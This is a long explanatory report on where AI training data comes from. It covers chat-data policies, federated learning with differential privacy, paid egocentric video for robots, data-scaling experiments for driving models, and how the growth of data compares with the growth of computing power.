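A question typed into ChatGPT or a similar app goes to the provider's servers, along with any photo, recording or file the user attaches. Whether the provider may train on this data depends mainly on the type of account and its settings.

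*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study of six American developers' privacy policies, found that all six train on chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some don't. The blog Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists the six as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic adopted this default in 2025. It also extended how long it keeps data from users who don't opt out, from 30 days to five years, according to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026).

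*AI Model Training Data Use*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, quotes OpenAI's 2026 policy as allowing training on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. In July 2026, ConductAtlas recorded that the consumer terms covered uploaded files as well as prompts. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content sent through its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. The same question from the same phone can therefore fall under different terms, depending on which app the person opens.

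These policies set out what data a provider may use, but not how much it uses. Even heavy use of this route would hardly show up in traffic figures. If a billion people each typed 200 words a day, at about six bytes per word, they would send 1.2 terabytes of text a day, or 36 terabytes a month. That is less than one part in 600,000 of monthly mobile uplink traffic, which is roughly 23 exabytes. Yet at four bytes per token, five days of this typing would exceed the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

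Not all of that text would be useful, since many people ask similar questions and some opt out. But chats show what people want from an AI system and how they react to its answers, which most web pages don't.

Most of the data that AI apps send is probably not typed text. Ericsson measured AI apps' share of traffic and the split between uplink and downlink on one network. At those rates, a phone using the average 25 gigabytes a month would send about 23 megabytes to AI apps, over 600 times as much data as typing 200 words a day for a month. Photos, speech, files and connection overhead would have to make up the rest.

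### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on examples spread across many phones. Google introduced the technique in 2016, and the survey *Federated Learning* (2025) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android keyboards among its early uses. The original method repeats four steps:

1. The server chooses a group of available phones and sends them the current model.
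2. Each phone trains its copy on local examples, such as sentences its owner has typed.
3. The phone returns an update, meaning the changes to the model's values, and keeps the examples.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and starts the next round with the new model.

For K phones, the average is

w_new = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

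Here w₁ stands for the model's values after training on the first phone, n₁ is the number of examples on that phone, and n is the total across all K phones. Suppose one phone has 100 examples and ends with a value of 0.60, while another has 300 and ends with 0.40. The new value is (100 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.40) / 400 = 0.45, which is closer to the result from the phone with more examples.

The thesis *Optimization Methods and Software for Federated Learning* (2025) explains that in federated learning, the raw data never leaves the phone. The phone sends a model update instead, which can be large. For a model with 10 million parameters, an uncompressed update would contain 10 million values and, at four bytes each, take up 40 megabytes. That is far more data than most people type in a year, so the upload traffic in this case greatly overstates the amount of data behind it.

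### How differential privacy adds noise

Keeping the text on the phone doesn't fully protect it, because an update or a finished model can still reveal an unusual phrase. Differential privacy limits this risk by making any result almost as likely with one person's data as without it. In its strictest form, the requirement is

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ by one person's data, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell from the result whether that person took part.

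In practice, the system first caps the size of each phone's update and shrinks any that exceed the cap. It then adds random noise to the combined updates. The noise multiplier z is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the cap. Google measures privacy loss on a related scale called zCDP, on which a single release with bell-curve noise costs

ρ = 1 / (2z²)

Doubling the noise cuts the privacy loss to a quarter. Training takes thousands of rounds, so the total privacy loss also depends on how often each phone contributes and how many rounds separate its contributions. The noise interferes less with training when more phones take part in each round, because their contributions add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

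### Google's keyboard

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two systems that Google has used to train models for its Gboard keyboard. The older one follows the four steps above. While it trained a Japanese model over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning that they were charging, were on Wi-Fi and had enough battery. Only 8.5 million of them (24%) contributed.

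The training ran for 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each, or 19.5 million contributions in total. Each participating phone contributed 2.3 times on average. The server was more likely to select phones that were often available, so the data overrepresented their owners.

In the new system, phones encrypt their training examples and upload them to Google instead of keeping them on the device. Only approved programs can decrypt the examples. These programs run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that is designed to keep even the server's operator from seeing the data. Google publishes the programs so that outsiders can check how they protect privacy. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations.

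For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Because Google has every upload before training starts, it can space out each phone's contributions. In an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, each phone contributed at most three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. For the same privacy loss, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

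Google tested new English keyboard models on groups of 3.5 million devices each. The best one had about a third of the privacy loss of the model already in use (0.215 against 0.641) and took three weeks to train instead of two months. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same. The value of the extra phones remains unclear, because the system and the privacy level changed along with the data.

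Google has so far used the new system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, about 1/7,000 the size of Chinchilla. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected servers and faster communication between them.

### Apple's noisy answers

Apple collects much less from each phone. The company says it doesn't train its foundation models, the large general models behind Apple Intelligence, on users' private data or interactions. Instead, it uses small signals from phones to choose artificial examples.

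To improve email summaries, Apple generates many synthetic emails with a language model. It turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents features such as topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares them with a sample of recent emails, which stay on the phone, and reports which synthetic email is the closest match, with noise added. Apple can then train on the most frequently chosen synthetic emails, or write variations of them for another round.

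Apple uses a simpler version for Genmoji, which creates emoji from typed descriptions. It asks phones whether they have seen a particular phrase, and some of them answer at random. Suppose each phone has a 50% chance of answering truthfully and otherwise tosses a coin. If 10% of phones have seen the phrase, the expected share of "yes" answers is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

Apple could work backwards from 30% to 10% without knowing which answers were true. With 100 phones, random variation would typically shift the estimate by about 9 percentage points, nearly as much as the true value of 10%. With a million phones, the shift would be about 0.09 points. The method therefore suits common phrases, and Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a phrase only if hundreds of people use it. Apple doesn't report how many phones take part or how much the features have improved.

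### People who film tasks for robots

Developers also want detailed video of how people use their hands, and some pay for it. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports on people who earn money by filming their household chores. The volume of this video is easier to establish because people record it specifically for training and collectors usually report it in hours.

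*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video from 12,227 people who wore phones on their heads while they worked. The median contributor recorded 21 minutes. Most of the footage comes from workplaces and shows skilled jobs such as wiring, sewing and engine repair. Software removed recordings in which the hands were mostly out of view, and cut out children, other people's faces and private text.

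The video takes up 43.5 terabytes, or 4.3 gigabytes per hour. Mobile networks carry that much uplink traffic about every five seconds.

Some larger collections use dedicated cameras instead of phones. One listed by Amirian and colleagues, Egocentric-100K, contains 100,405 hours of manual labour. Shao (2026) reports in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* that the start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers to wear its own small camera. The company says it collected over a million hours in its first month of testing and aims for more than 10 million by March 2027. By comparison, *HumanScale* puts all public recordings of robots at about 20,000 hours. Even at 4.3 gigabytes per hour, a million hours would equal about 0.02% of one month's mobile uplink.

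Several teams have tested whether training on more human video improves robots. Each team varied the amount of human video and kept the robot-specific training fixed. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured success in simulation, while *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) covers four tasks on real robots. *ZEGO* (2026) summarises a test of Dyna Robotics' Dyna-2 model on 14 real tasks.

| Test | Hours of human video | Result | Source |
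|---|---|---|---|
| EgoStudy, first model type | About 18 to 1,850 | Success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
| EgoStudy, second model type | About 18 to 1,850 | Success rose from 39.6% to 45.4% | Yuan and colleagues |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.6 | 0 to 7,831 | Success rose at every increase | *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* |
| Dyna-2 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Mean score rose from 20% to 53% | *ZEGO* |

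The gains in simulation are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them. Yuan and colleagues ran 240 trials per model, so the increases amount to 13 and 14 extra successes. Their measurements of prediction error are stronger evidence. On recordings of a real two-handed robot, the error in predicting wrist movement fell by about a fifth for both models, but predictions of finger movement didn't improve consistently.

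Dyna-2's gain is larger, but it took a thousand times as much video. Each tenfold increase in video added 11 percentage points on average. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that much of the coverage instead quoted a rise from 20% to 80–90%, which came from a single manufacturing task.

The selection and variety of video matter as well as the number of hours. Yuan and colleagues started with about 18,000 hours of raw video and kept a tenth of it. Training on tabletop video from a single source produced 2.8 to 5.7 times as much error as training on a similar amount from mixed sources. They caution that the robot training also differed between the two, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

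More video also helps with some skills much more than others. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how a scene will change as a person's hands move. Increasing the training video from 300 to 30,000 hours improved predictions of the hands much more than of the objects they handled. In one example, the best model put the hands in almost exactly the right place but predicted the wrong shape for the paper they were folding.

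A better method could also replace a lot of data. Dong and colleagues gave some models a moving skeleton of the person's arms and hands as an extra input. These models predicted the hands better with 1,000 hours of video than the standard models did with 30,000. The standard models did improve with more video, but not because of the data alone, since the runs with more video also used more computing power.

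### Why most phone traffic takes none of these routes

Most mobile traffic consists of copies of videos, and a developer could get each video once from the platform. Much of what phones upload is also unavailable to developers. End-to-end encryption allows only the sender and recipients to read a message, so neither the network operator nor the messaging service can train on its contents.

Companies may be able to read other data they store, such as photo backups and location histories. Whether a company can train on this data depends on the law and on what it has promised its users. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that AI training counts as processing. Possible bases include consent and "legitimate interest", which requires the company to weigh its own interests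 against those of the people concerned.

Meta relied on legitimate interest to train on public posts. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted this in May 2025 and found no breach of the GDPR or the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). The court was ruling on an urgent request for an injunction, so the question isn't settled. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told Computer Weekly that he expects the EU's top court to decide it eventually. The ruling concerned public data, so it doesn't give companies general permission to train on private photos or messages.

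The GDPR also requires companies to tell people how they use personal data, and to delete it once they no longer need it. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million over its handling of location data, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ireland’s data watchdog has fined Google €403M over location data*. The regulator found that Google had broken rules on lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and how long it may keep data. The findings cover May 2018 to February 2020, and Google says it has since updated its policies. A developer training AI on people's location histories would have to follow the same GDPR rules, although the case wasn't about AI training.

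American users have less protection against training by default. The researchers who studied chat policies called for a comprehensive federal privacy law (Stanford University, 2025).

European limits on using personal data for AI may loosen. In October 2026, EU governments approved a draft change to the GDPR that would generally treat this use as a legitimate interest, according to noyb's *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group that opposes the change, warns that companies could use decades of chats and social media posts without consent. The draft keeps a right to object in specific cases and is not yet law.

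## Experiments on how much more driving data improves a model

Company figures show only how much driving data is available. To measure how much a model gains from it, researchers train the same kind of model on different amounts and compare the results. Most of these experiments use imitation learning, in which a model learns by copying recorded drivers.

Researchers test the trained models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model predicts where a recorded car will go over the next few seconds, and researchers measure how far the prediction is from what the driver did. The recording is fixed, so the model's mistakes don't change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a car, usually in a simulator, and has to deal with the situations its mistakes lead to. More data usually improves open-loop scores, but the gains shrink as the dataset grows. Studies disagree on whether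 more data keeps improving closed-loop driving.

### Nvidia's study of 16 to 8,192 hours

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia trained a small driving model on ten datasets. Each dataset was twice the size of the one before and included all of its data. The smallest contained 16 hours of driving and the largest 8,192 hours, or over 400,000 kilometres in more than ten countries.

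The main version of the model received an image from a front camera, the car's current motion, and an instruction such as an upcoming turn. It used these to predict the car's path over the next three seconds as 15 points. Naumann and colleagues left out the car's earlier movements because the model could predict so much of the next few seconds from them that it might learn little from the road itself.

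The researchers also kept the training and test regions apart. They grouped drives that passed through the same map grid cell, about 50 metres across, and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. Without this step, a model could score well by memorising particular streets.

Their main measure was the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the end of the three seconds. The error was 0.936 metres with 4,096 hours of data and 0.912 metres with 8,192, so the last doubling reduced it by 2.6%. This curve fitted the results well:

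error = floor + b × hours^c

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the largest error is scaled to 1, the floor is 0.543, b is 1.358 and c is −0.396. Two other open-loop measures also gave values of c near −0.4. Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the error above the floor, but by 8,192 hours there is little left to remove:

0.543 + 1.358 × 8,192^(−0.396) ≈ 0.543 + 0.038 = 0.581

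On this curve, unlimited driving data would reduce the remaining error by at most about 6.6% (0.038/0.581), so small further gains need very large amounts of data.

| Further cut in error | Extra driving predicted | Time Tesla owners take to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours | Just over a minute |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours | Under ten minutes |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours | About an hour and a half |

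The last column uses the 4.4 million hours a day implied by Tesla's "500 years of driving". A large fleet could easily supply the extra driving, but a company would still have to upload, store and train on the data. A 5% cut would also be a small gain, less than 5 centimetres, and would take extra driving equal to 33 times the largest dataset.

The true requirements may be even higher. To check such predictions, Naumann and colleagues fitted the curve to results from datasets of up to 2,048 hours and used it to predict the results from larger ones. The curve predicted 2,593 hours for an error that took 4,096 hours to reach, and 4,793 hours for one that took 8,192, so the model needed 1.6 to 1.7 times as much driving as predicted. At the largest size, it needed nearly three times as much as predicted for turns, but less than predicted for lane changes.

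Such predictions depend heavily on whether the curve has a floor. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, trained a model on up to 4 million short recordings, about 30,000 hours in total. The model's open-loop error fell in proportion to (number of recordings)^(−0.188), with no floor. On that curve, cutting the error by 5% takes about 31% more data, however much the developer already has.

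The two studies used different models and measures, so the curves don't directly contradict each other. But Naumann and colleagues also tried a curve without a floor, and it missed the flattening that became visible in their results only above about 1,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues trained for longer on larger datasets, using about 50 times as many training steps on the largest as on the smallest, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra computation.

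Nvidia's error floor was partly due to the limited capacity of its main model, so it isn't a fixed limit for driving models. The main model had only 18.4 million parameters. A version with a larger image network, and 31.5 million parameters in total, matched the main model's best error using about 3,000 hours of data, or 63% less. For lane changes, it needed 78% less data.

The average error also hides differences between manoeuvres, because nearly 92% of the data showed cars staying in their lane. When Naumann and colleagues used three cameras instead of one, the overall error barely changed, but predictions for turns and lane changes improved by 4–5% on the 512-hour dataset.

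The closed-loop results were much worse. Naumann and colleagues ran the models in Nvidia's simulator on two highway scenes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane, and measured the average distance a car covered before it left the drivable area. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Another 32-fold increase in data didn't help, and neither did enlarging the planning part of the network.

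Naumann and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is covariate shift, where driving involves situations that weren't in the model's training data. Human drivers rarely drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small error by the model puts the car in a position less common in the training data, which makes another error more likely. Naumann and colleagues propose adding examples of cars returning to the centre of the lane, or training the model in closed loop, where its decisions affect the situations that follow.

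### How Waymo divided computing power between model and data

Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo studied a much larger range and asked how best to use a fixed amount of computing power. They used the 447,000-hour dataset described in the opening section, which has about 55 times as much driving as Nvidia's largest set. All of it came from human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

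As with language models, each budget has a best model size, and smaller or larger models do worse. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the errors form a U-shaped curve. Baniodeh and colleagues fitted a parabola to it:

L(N) = a × (log N − log N_best)² + L_best

N is the number of parameters, a sets how steep the curve is, and L_best is the lowest loss, reached at size N_best. They fitted the same kind of curve to the number of training examples. Repeating this at all seven budgets showed how the best choices change with compute C:

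best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

Waymo's results imply that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Waymo's exponents for these growth rates have an uncertainty of 0.08 for model size and 0.06 for data, so the true rates could be much closer together.

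The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models at the same compute. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the smaller models can process about 50 times as many tokens. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more examples because most recordings show common behaviour, such as driving straight ahead, so a model has to process many recordings to learn less common behaviour. They say this may be a reason to collect more data or choose training examples better.

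But they also suggest that a small model may be enough, because driving may depend more on spatial reasoning and less on stored knowledge than language does. Their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a shortage of data, because it measured the best use of compute and not the value of new recordings.

Waymo's results also levelled off towards a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from real unpredictability in how people drive, the limited dataset, repeated training on it, overlapping examples, or the simplified description of the road that the model received.

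For the closed-loop test, the models were briefly retrained to follow a route and then run in simulated scenes lasting 30 seconds. Some other road users replayed recorded movements, while others could react to the car. Every tenth of a second, the model produced 128 possible paths, and one was selected using a rule that favoured closeness to the other paths and progress along the route. A run failed if the car collided with something or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

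As training compute increased, failures fell and open-loop scores improved. This result is more favorable to scaling than Nvidia's, but the failure count combines collisions with driving too slowly or too fast, so collisions may not have fallen by the same proportion.

### Why the closed-loop results differ

Nvidia added data to a model of fixed size. Waymo increased model size, data and compute together, so its result doesn't establish how much extra driving data alone would improve closed-loop driving. Baniodeh and colleagues say earlier studies failed to find closed-loop gains partly because they compared models with different designs. Nvidia's study doesn't have this problem, because it kept the design the same as the data grew.

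The two models also took different inputs. Nvidia's learned from real camera images and then drove using computer-generated ones. Waymo's received positions, speeds and road outlines, which look much the same in a simulator as in a recording. Naumann and colleagues tried to reduce the visual mismatch by altering their training images, but the plateau remained.

Other studies suggest that the visual mismatch isn't the whole explanation. Zheng and colleagues tested their models in a simulator that reconstructed real recorded scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. They warn that their open-loop and closed-loop tests didn't fully match, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare.

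Experiments provide stronger evidence that the way a model represents its choices is a cause. If a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, a model trained to give a single path may average the two routes and steer into the obstacle. Waymo's model could represent both options because it learned a probability for each possible movement, while Nvidia's had to give a single path.

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues compared a planner that gives a single answer with a diffusion planner, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible plans. They trained both on five datasets of simulated driving, each about twice the size of the last, and then tested them on 220 short routes.

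The single-answer planner did slightly better with little data, but its improvement slowed after about 8,000 scenes. The diffusion planner kept improving at a steady rate with each doubling of the data, up to the largest dataset. This supports the idea that a model's design can determine whether more data helps. However, the recordings came from a rule-based driver in the same simulator, so the experiment involved neither the variety of human driving nor the change from real to simulated images.

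Holtz and colleagues also showed that open-loop error can be a poor measure of how well a model drives. Early in their experiments, they compressed the model's map of its surroundings so that the model had fewer details to attend to. The share of test routes it completed successfully rose from 36% to 57%, but its open-loop error hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect the more detailed map had led the model to rely on coincidental landmarks.

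Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined the internals of driving models to see what they learn as training data grows. Their imitation model received positions and map data, much like Waymo's, but its closed-loop performance levelled off at around 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only about 50 hours of driving. Simple inputs therefore don't guarantee that a model will keep improving with more data.

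Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's predictions of nearby cars from its internal values. Models trained on more driving data were better at ignoring distant vehicles that were unlikely to matter, but they still failed to pick out the most dangerous vehicle in time. The internal signal for nearby cars became clearly concentrated around the model's own car only in the last second before a collision.

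When Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles from test scenes, the models left the road more often, even though the change should have made driving easier. This suggests the models had partly learned to use other cars as a guide to where to drive. The effect was smaller in models trained on more data. When the researchers corrected a wrong prediction inside a model, its planned path often improved. They read those plans from internal values and didn't drive the corrected models through the scenes, so the experiment doesn't show how many collisions the correction would prevent.

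| Study | Input | What the planner produces | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | One path | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions and map data | Many possible paths | Failures kept falling as model, data and compute grew |
| Zheng and colleagues | Cameras and laser scanner | Several scored paths | Safety and comfort gains slowed after about 1,500 hours |
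| Holtz and colleagues | Simulated cameras | One plan, or a sample from many | Only the sampling planner kept improving steadily |
| Jeon and colleagues | Positions and map data | The car's next action | Little gain after about 50 hours |

Differences between the tests may also explain some of the disagreement. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car takes 36 seconds to cover the one kilometre at which Nvidia's results levelled off, which is longer than a whole Waymo scene. Waymo's test could therefore miss errors that build up slowly. Nvidia's test included little of the traffic that makes city driving difficult.

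Several comparisons that could settle the matter are missing. None of these studies ran one model in both companies' simulators, or gave Nvidia's planner Waymo's kind of output while keeping the data unchanged. Waymo also didn't publish closed-loop results for a model of fixed size trained on increasing amounts of driving. The range of data could matter too, since Nvidia stopped at 8,192 hours and its planner might start improving again with far more, but nothing in its results suggests this.

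### Which driving helps most

Tesla searches for rare events on the assumption that they improve a model more than routine driving does. Zheng and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of recordings while keeping the total at 2 million. They chose two kinds of scene on which the model did badly: changing lanes near side roads and joining a highway's main carriageway.

For the lane changes, increasing the number of recordings from 4,972 to 7,218 cut the open-loop error by about 10%, and increasing it to 21,836 cut the error by 33%. The extra recordings made up less than 1% of the dataset. Based on the study's overall curve, reducing the average error by a third would take about eight times as much data of every kind.

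Results were similar for joining the highway, with far fewer examples. Increasing the number of recordings from 643 to 2,569 reduced the error by about a quarter, from 0.786 to 0.593 metres. These gains apply only to the two chosen kinds of scene. Since the total stayed constant, the extra examples replaced other driving, and Zheng and colleagues don't report whether performance elsewhere got worse.

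However, a larger general collection of recordings can help with some rare events even when it contains no examples of them. In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed all recordings of cars steering around obstacles on highways from the training data. With 50,000 other recordings, the model did worse on these scenes than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million, it did better on them than on some familiar scenes. It had apparently combined what it had seen of fast driving with what it had seen of steering around obstacles at low speed.

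Choosing data well is itself difficult, because a clip that improves one skill may do little for another. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided recordings by city and ran small trials to estimate how quickly the benefit of each city's data runs out. They used this formula:

gain = a × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

Here n is the number of clips added, a is the most that the city's data could contribute, and τ controls how quickly the benefit levels off. The method adds one clip at a time, each from the city with the largest expected gain. The first clips came from Boston and Singapore, and later ones came mostly from Pittsburgh, where the benefit lasted longer. Data from Las Vegas could contribute the least, and its benefit levelled off early.

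The method needed about 80% fewer clips than random selection to reach the same driving score. The reduction was 60–70% on a dataset that already concentrated on difficult driving, because it had less routine footage to remove.

Some plausible rules for selecting clips did worse than random selection. Dimlioglu and colleagues also tried choosing the clips on which the model was least certain. With 4,000 clips, this scored 73.5, compared with 80.4 for random selection and 84.3 for their own method. The result shows that unusual or confusing footage isn't automatically good training data, though uncertainty could still be a useful trigger in a car.

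The experiment's 4,000 ten-second clips amount to about 11 hours, which is tiny by industry standards. A fleet operator chooses from millions of hours, where routine driving is even more common, so selection could save more. But the remaining errors may be harder to find once the model has learned the easy cases.

### Learning more from the same recordings

A driving model takes in far more data than it outputs, so training it only to predict the driver's actions makes little use of each recording. Training it to predict the next image as well gives it much more to learn from, including how other cars move and how the view changes when the driver brakes.

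Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of driving data affects two types of model in *DriveVLA-W0*, using datasets of 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions over three seconds.

| Model and training task | Error with 700,000 frames | Error with 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| First model, actions only | 1.54 m | 1.48 m |
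| First model, actions and images | 1.60 m | 1.06 m |
| Second model, actions only | 1.42 m | 1.11 m |
| Second model, actions and images | 1.34 m | 1.06 m |

A hundredfold increase in data reduced the first model's error by 4% when it learned from actions alone and by 34% when it also predicted images. The same increase reduced the second model's distance error by 21–22%, with or without image prediction.

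Collision rates gave more consistent support. As the dataset grew from 700,000 to 70 million frames, the second model's collision rate fell by 41% with image prediction and by 22% without it. The test set contained only 100 difficult scenarios, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Li and colleagues found that image prediction clearly helped at the largest scale, but how much it helped depends heavily on the model and the measure.

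Developers can also add information to recordings they already have. For the model described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia added written explanations that connect what is visible on the road to the driver's decision. It then trained the model further, rewarding good reasoning and actions that matched it. In closed-loop simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that predicted only paths. The improvement came from better labels and training, so a count of driving hours wouldn't reflect it.

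Training repeatedly on the same footage may work well for some tasks. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports more than 200 training runs for models that generate driving video. Repeated clips helped about as much as new ones, so the amount of footage was not yet the limiting factor. The proposed explanation is that this type of model adds different random noise to a clip on each pass, so it never trains on exactly the same input twice. The result applies to the quality of generated video, and a model that chooses how to drive may need new data sooner.

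Cars also record other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether these recordings could replace recordings of the car's own actions. They trained models to predict the movements of road users other than Waymo's own car, then tested them on that car. The models could predict its movements without further training, and their predictions improved as training compute increased.

Ten miles of recordings without the Waymo car's own movements improved the models about as much as two or three miles that included them. Such recordings could still be useful in a new city, where a company might have footage of local traffic but little driving of its own. The comparison measured prediction error, not closed-loop driving, and all the observations came from Waymo vehicles with the same sensors. Footage from roadside cameras or ordinary dashcams, which capture less of the scene, could be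 less useful.

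## Growth of data compared with growth of computing power

Waymo's results imply that a developer who gets more computing power should also train on more driving data. Developers can't keep doing this if the supply of data grows too slowly. In the periods with good figures, computing power has grown much faster than data.

### Growth from 1986 to 2007

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the best-known early comparison. It covers 60 kinds of technology, from books, vinyl records and X-ray film to hard disks and supercomputers, and draws on more than 1,100 sources.

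For storage, they counted installed capacity, whether or not it was used. For communication, they counted what people actually sent or received in a year, including copies. They converted both into "optimally compressed" bytes so that wasteful file formats wouldn't inflate the totals. For computing, they added up the instructions per second that the world's machines could carry out.

General-purpose computing grew 58% a year, two-way telecommunication 28% and storage 23%. *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2012) revised the rate for computing to 61% and the rate for storage to 25%. With these revisions, computing doubled every 17 months, telecommunication every 34 and storage every 37. Broadcasting, which carried most of the information, grew about 7% a year.

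The revision changed some totals much more than the growth rates. It lowered the estimate of information communicated in 2007 from almost 2 zettabytes to 1.15. A large error in a total has a much smaller effect on the annual growth rate, because the error is spread over 21 years. If the true telecommunication total for 2007 were half the estimate, growth would have been about 24% a year instead of 28%.

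The gap adds up over time. At the revised rates, computing power per byte of telecommunication rose about 120-fold:

(1.61/1.28)^21 ≈ 120

Data has grown more slowly than computing power since long before the current AI boom, and people kept finding uses for the extra computing power. A gap in growth rates therefore isn't enough to show that a data shortage is coming. This history is weaker evidence about AI, though, because most computers in that period weren't learning from data.

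The 61% also excludes graphics chips, the type that matters most for AI today because modern AI chips descend from them. Hilbert and López counted graphics chips separately as application-specific computers, along with signal processors and the small controllers in appliances. This group's computing power grew 86% a year, and by 2007 graphics chips supplied most of the world's computing power. The 86% is less reliable than the rate for general-purpose machines because the sample of specialised computers was incomplete.

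### How Epoch AI counts computing power

According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 a year since 2024, and the training compute of leading language models has multiplied by about 5 a year since 2020.

The chip figure starts with company accounts, because most chip designers don't publish how many chips they sell. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers estimate sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, by splitting its AI computing revenue among chip models, based on the company's comments to investors, and dividing each model's share by an estimated price per chip. For Google's chips, they estimate what Google pays its supplier Broadcom and how much each chip costs to make. The Amazon figures rely mainly on a company disclosure, and the Huawei figures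 rely on outside analysts.

They then convert every chip into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 B300 chips at about $43,000 each, for a total of $23.3 billion. Each B300 is rated at roughly 2.53 H100-equivalents, so together they equal about 1.37 million.

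Nvidia's chief executive disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. These figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low, but that is close for a count based on revenue and press reports of prices.

Most estimates for individual chips have a 90% interval that spans about a factor of two. Errors in these estimates would affect the growth rate only if they changed from one chip generation to the next, because a constant error would cancel out.

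Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Some chips that have been sold may also not be running yet. Buyers had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes one quarter, only about 16 million were in operation.

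Figures for training compute come from a separate database of AI models, maintained by Epoch AI. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, Epoch AI uses the developer's own figure where there is one and otherwise estimates the number of operations, for instance from the type of chip and how long the chips ran.

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for the fivefold growth. Growth since 2010 has been similar, at 4.4 times a year.

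The recent trend is less certain than the interval suggests. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. The largest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The previous record in Epoch AI's summary was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

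The record therefore rose less than twofold in 14 months, or about 1.7 times a year. Fivefold annual growth would have raised it more than sixfold. Growth in the largest runs may have slowed, but two models are too few to establish a new trend, especially when so many competitors are missing.

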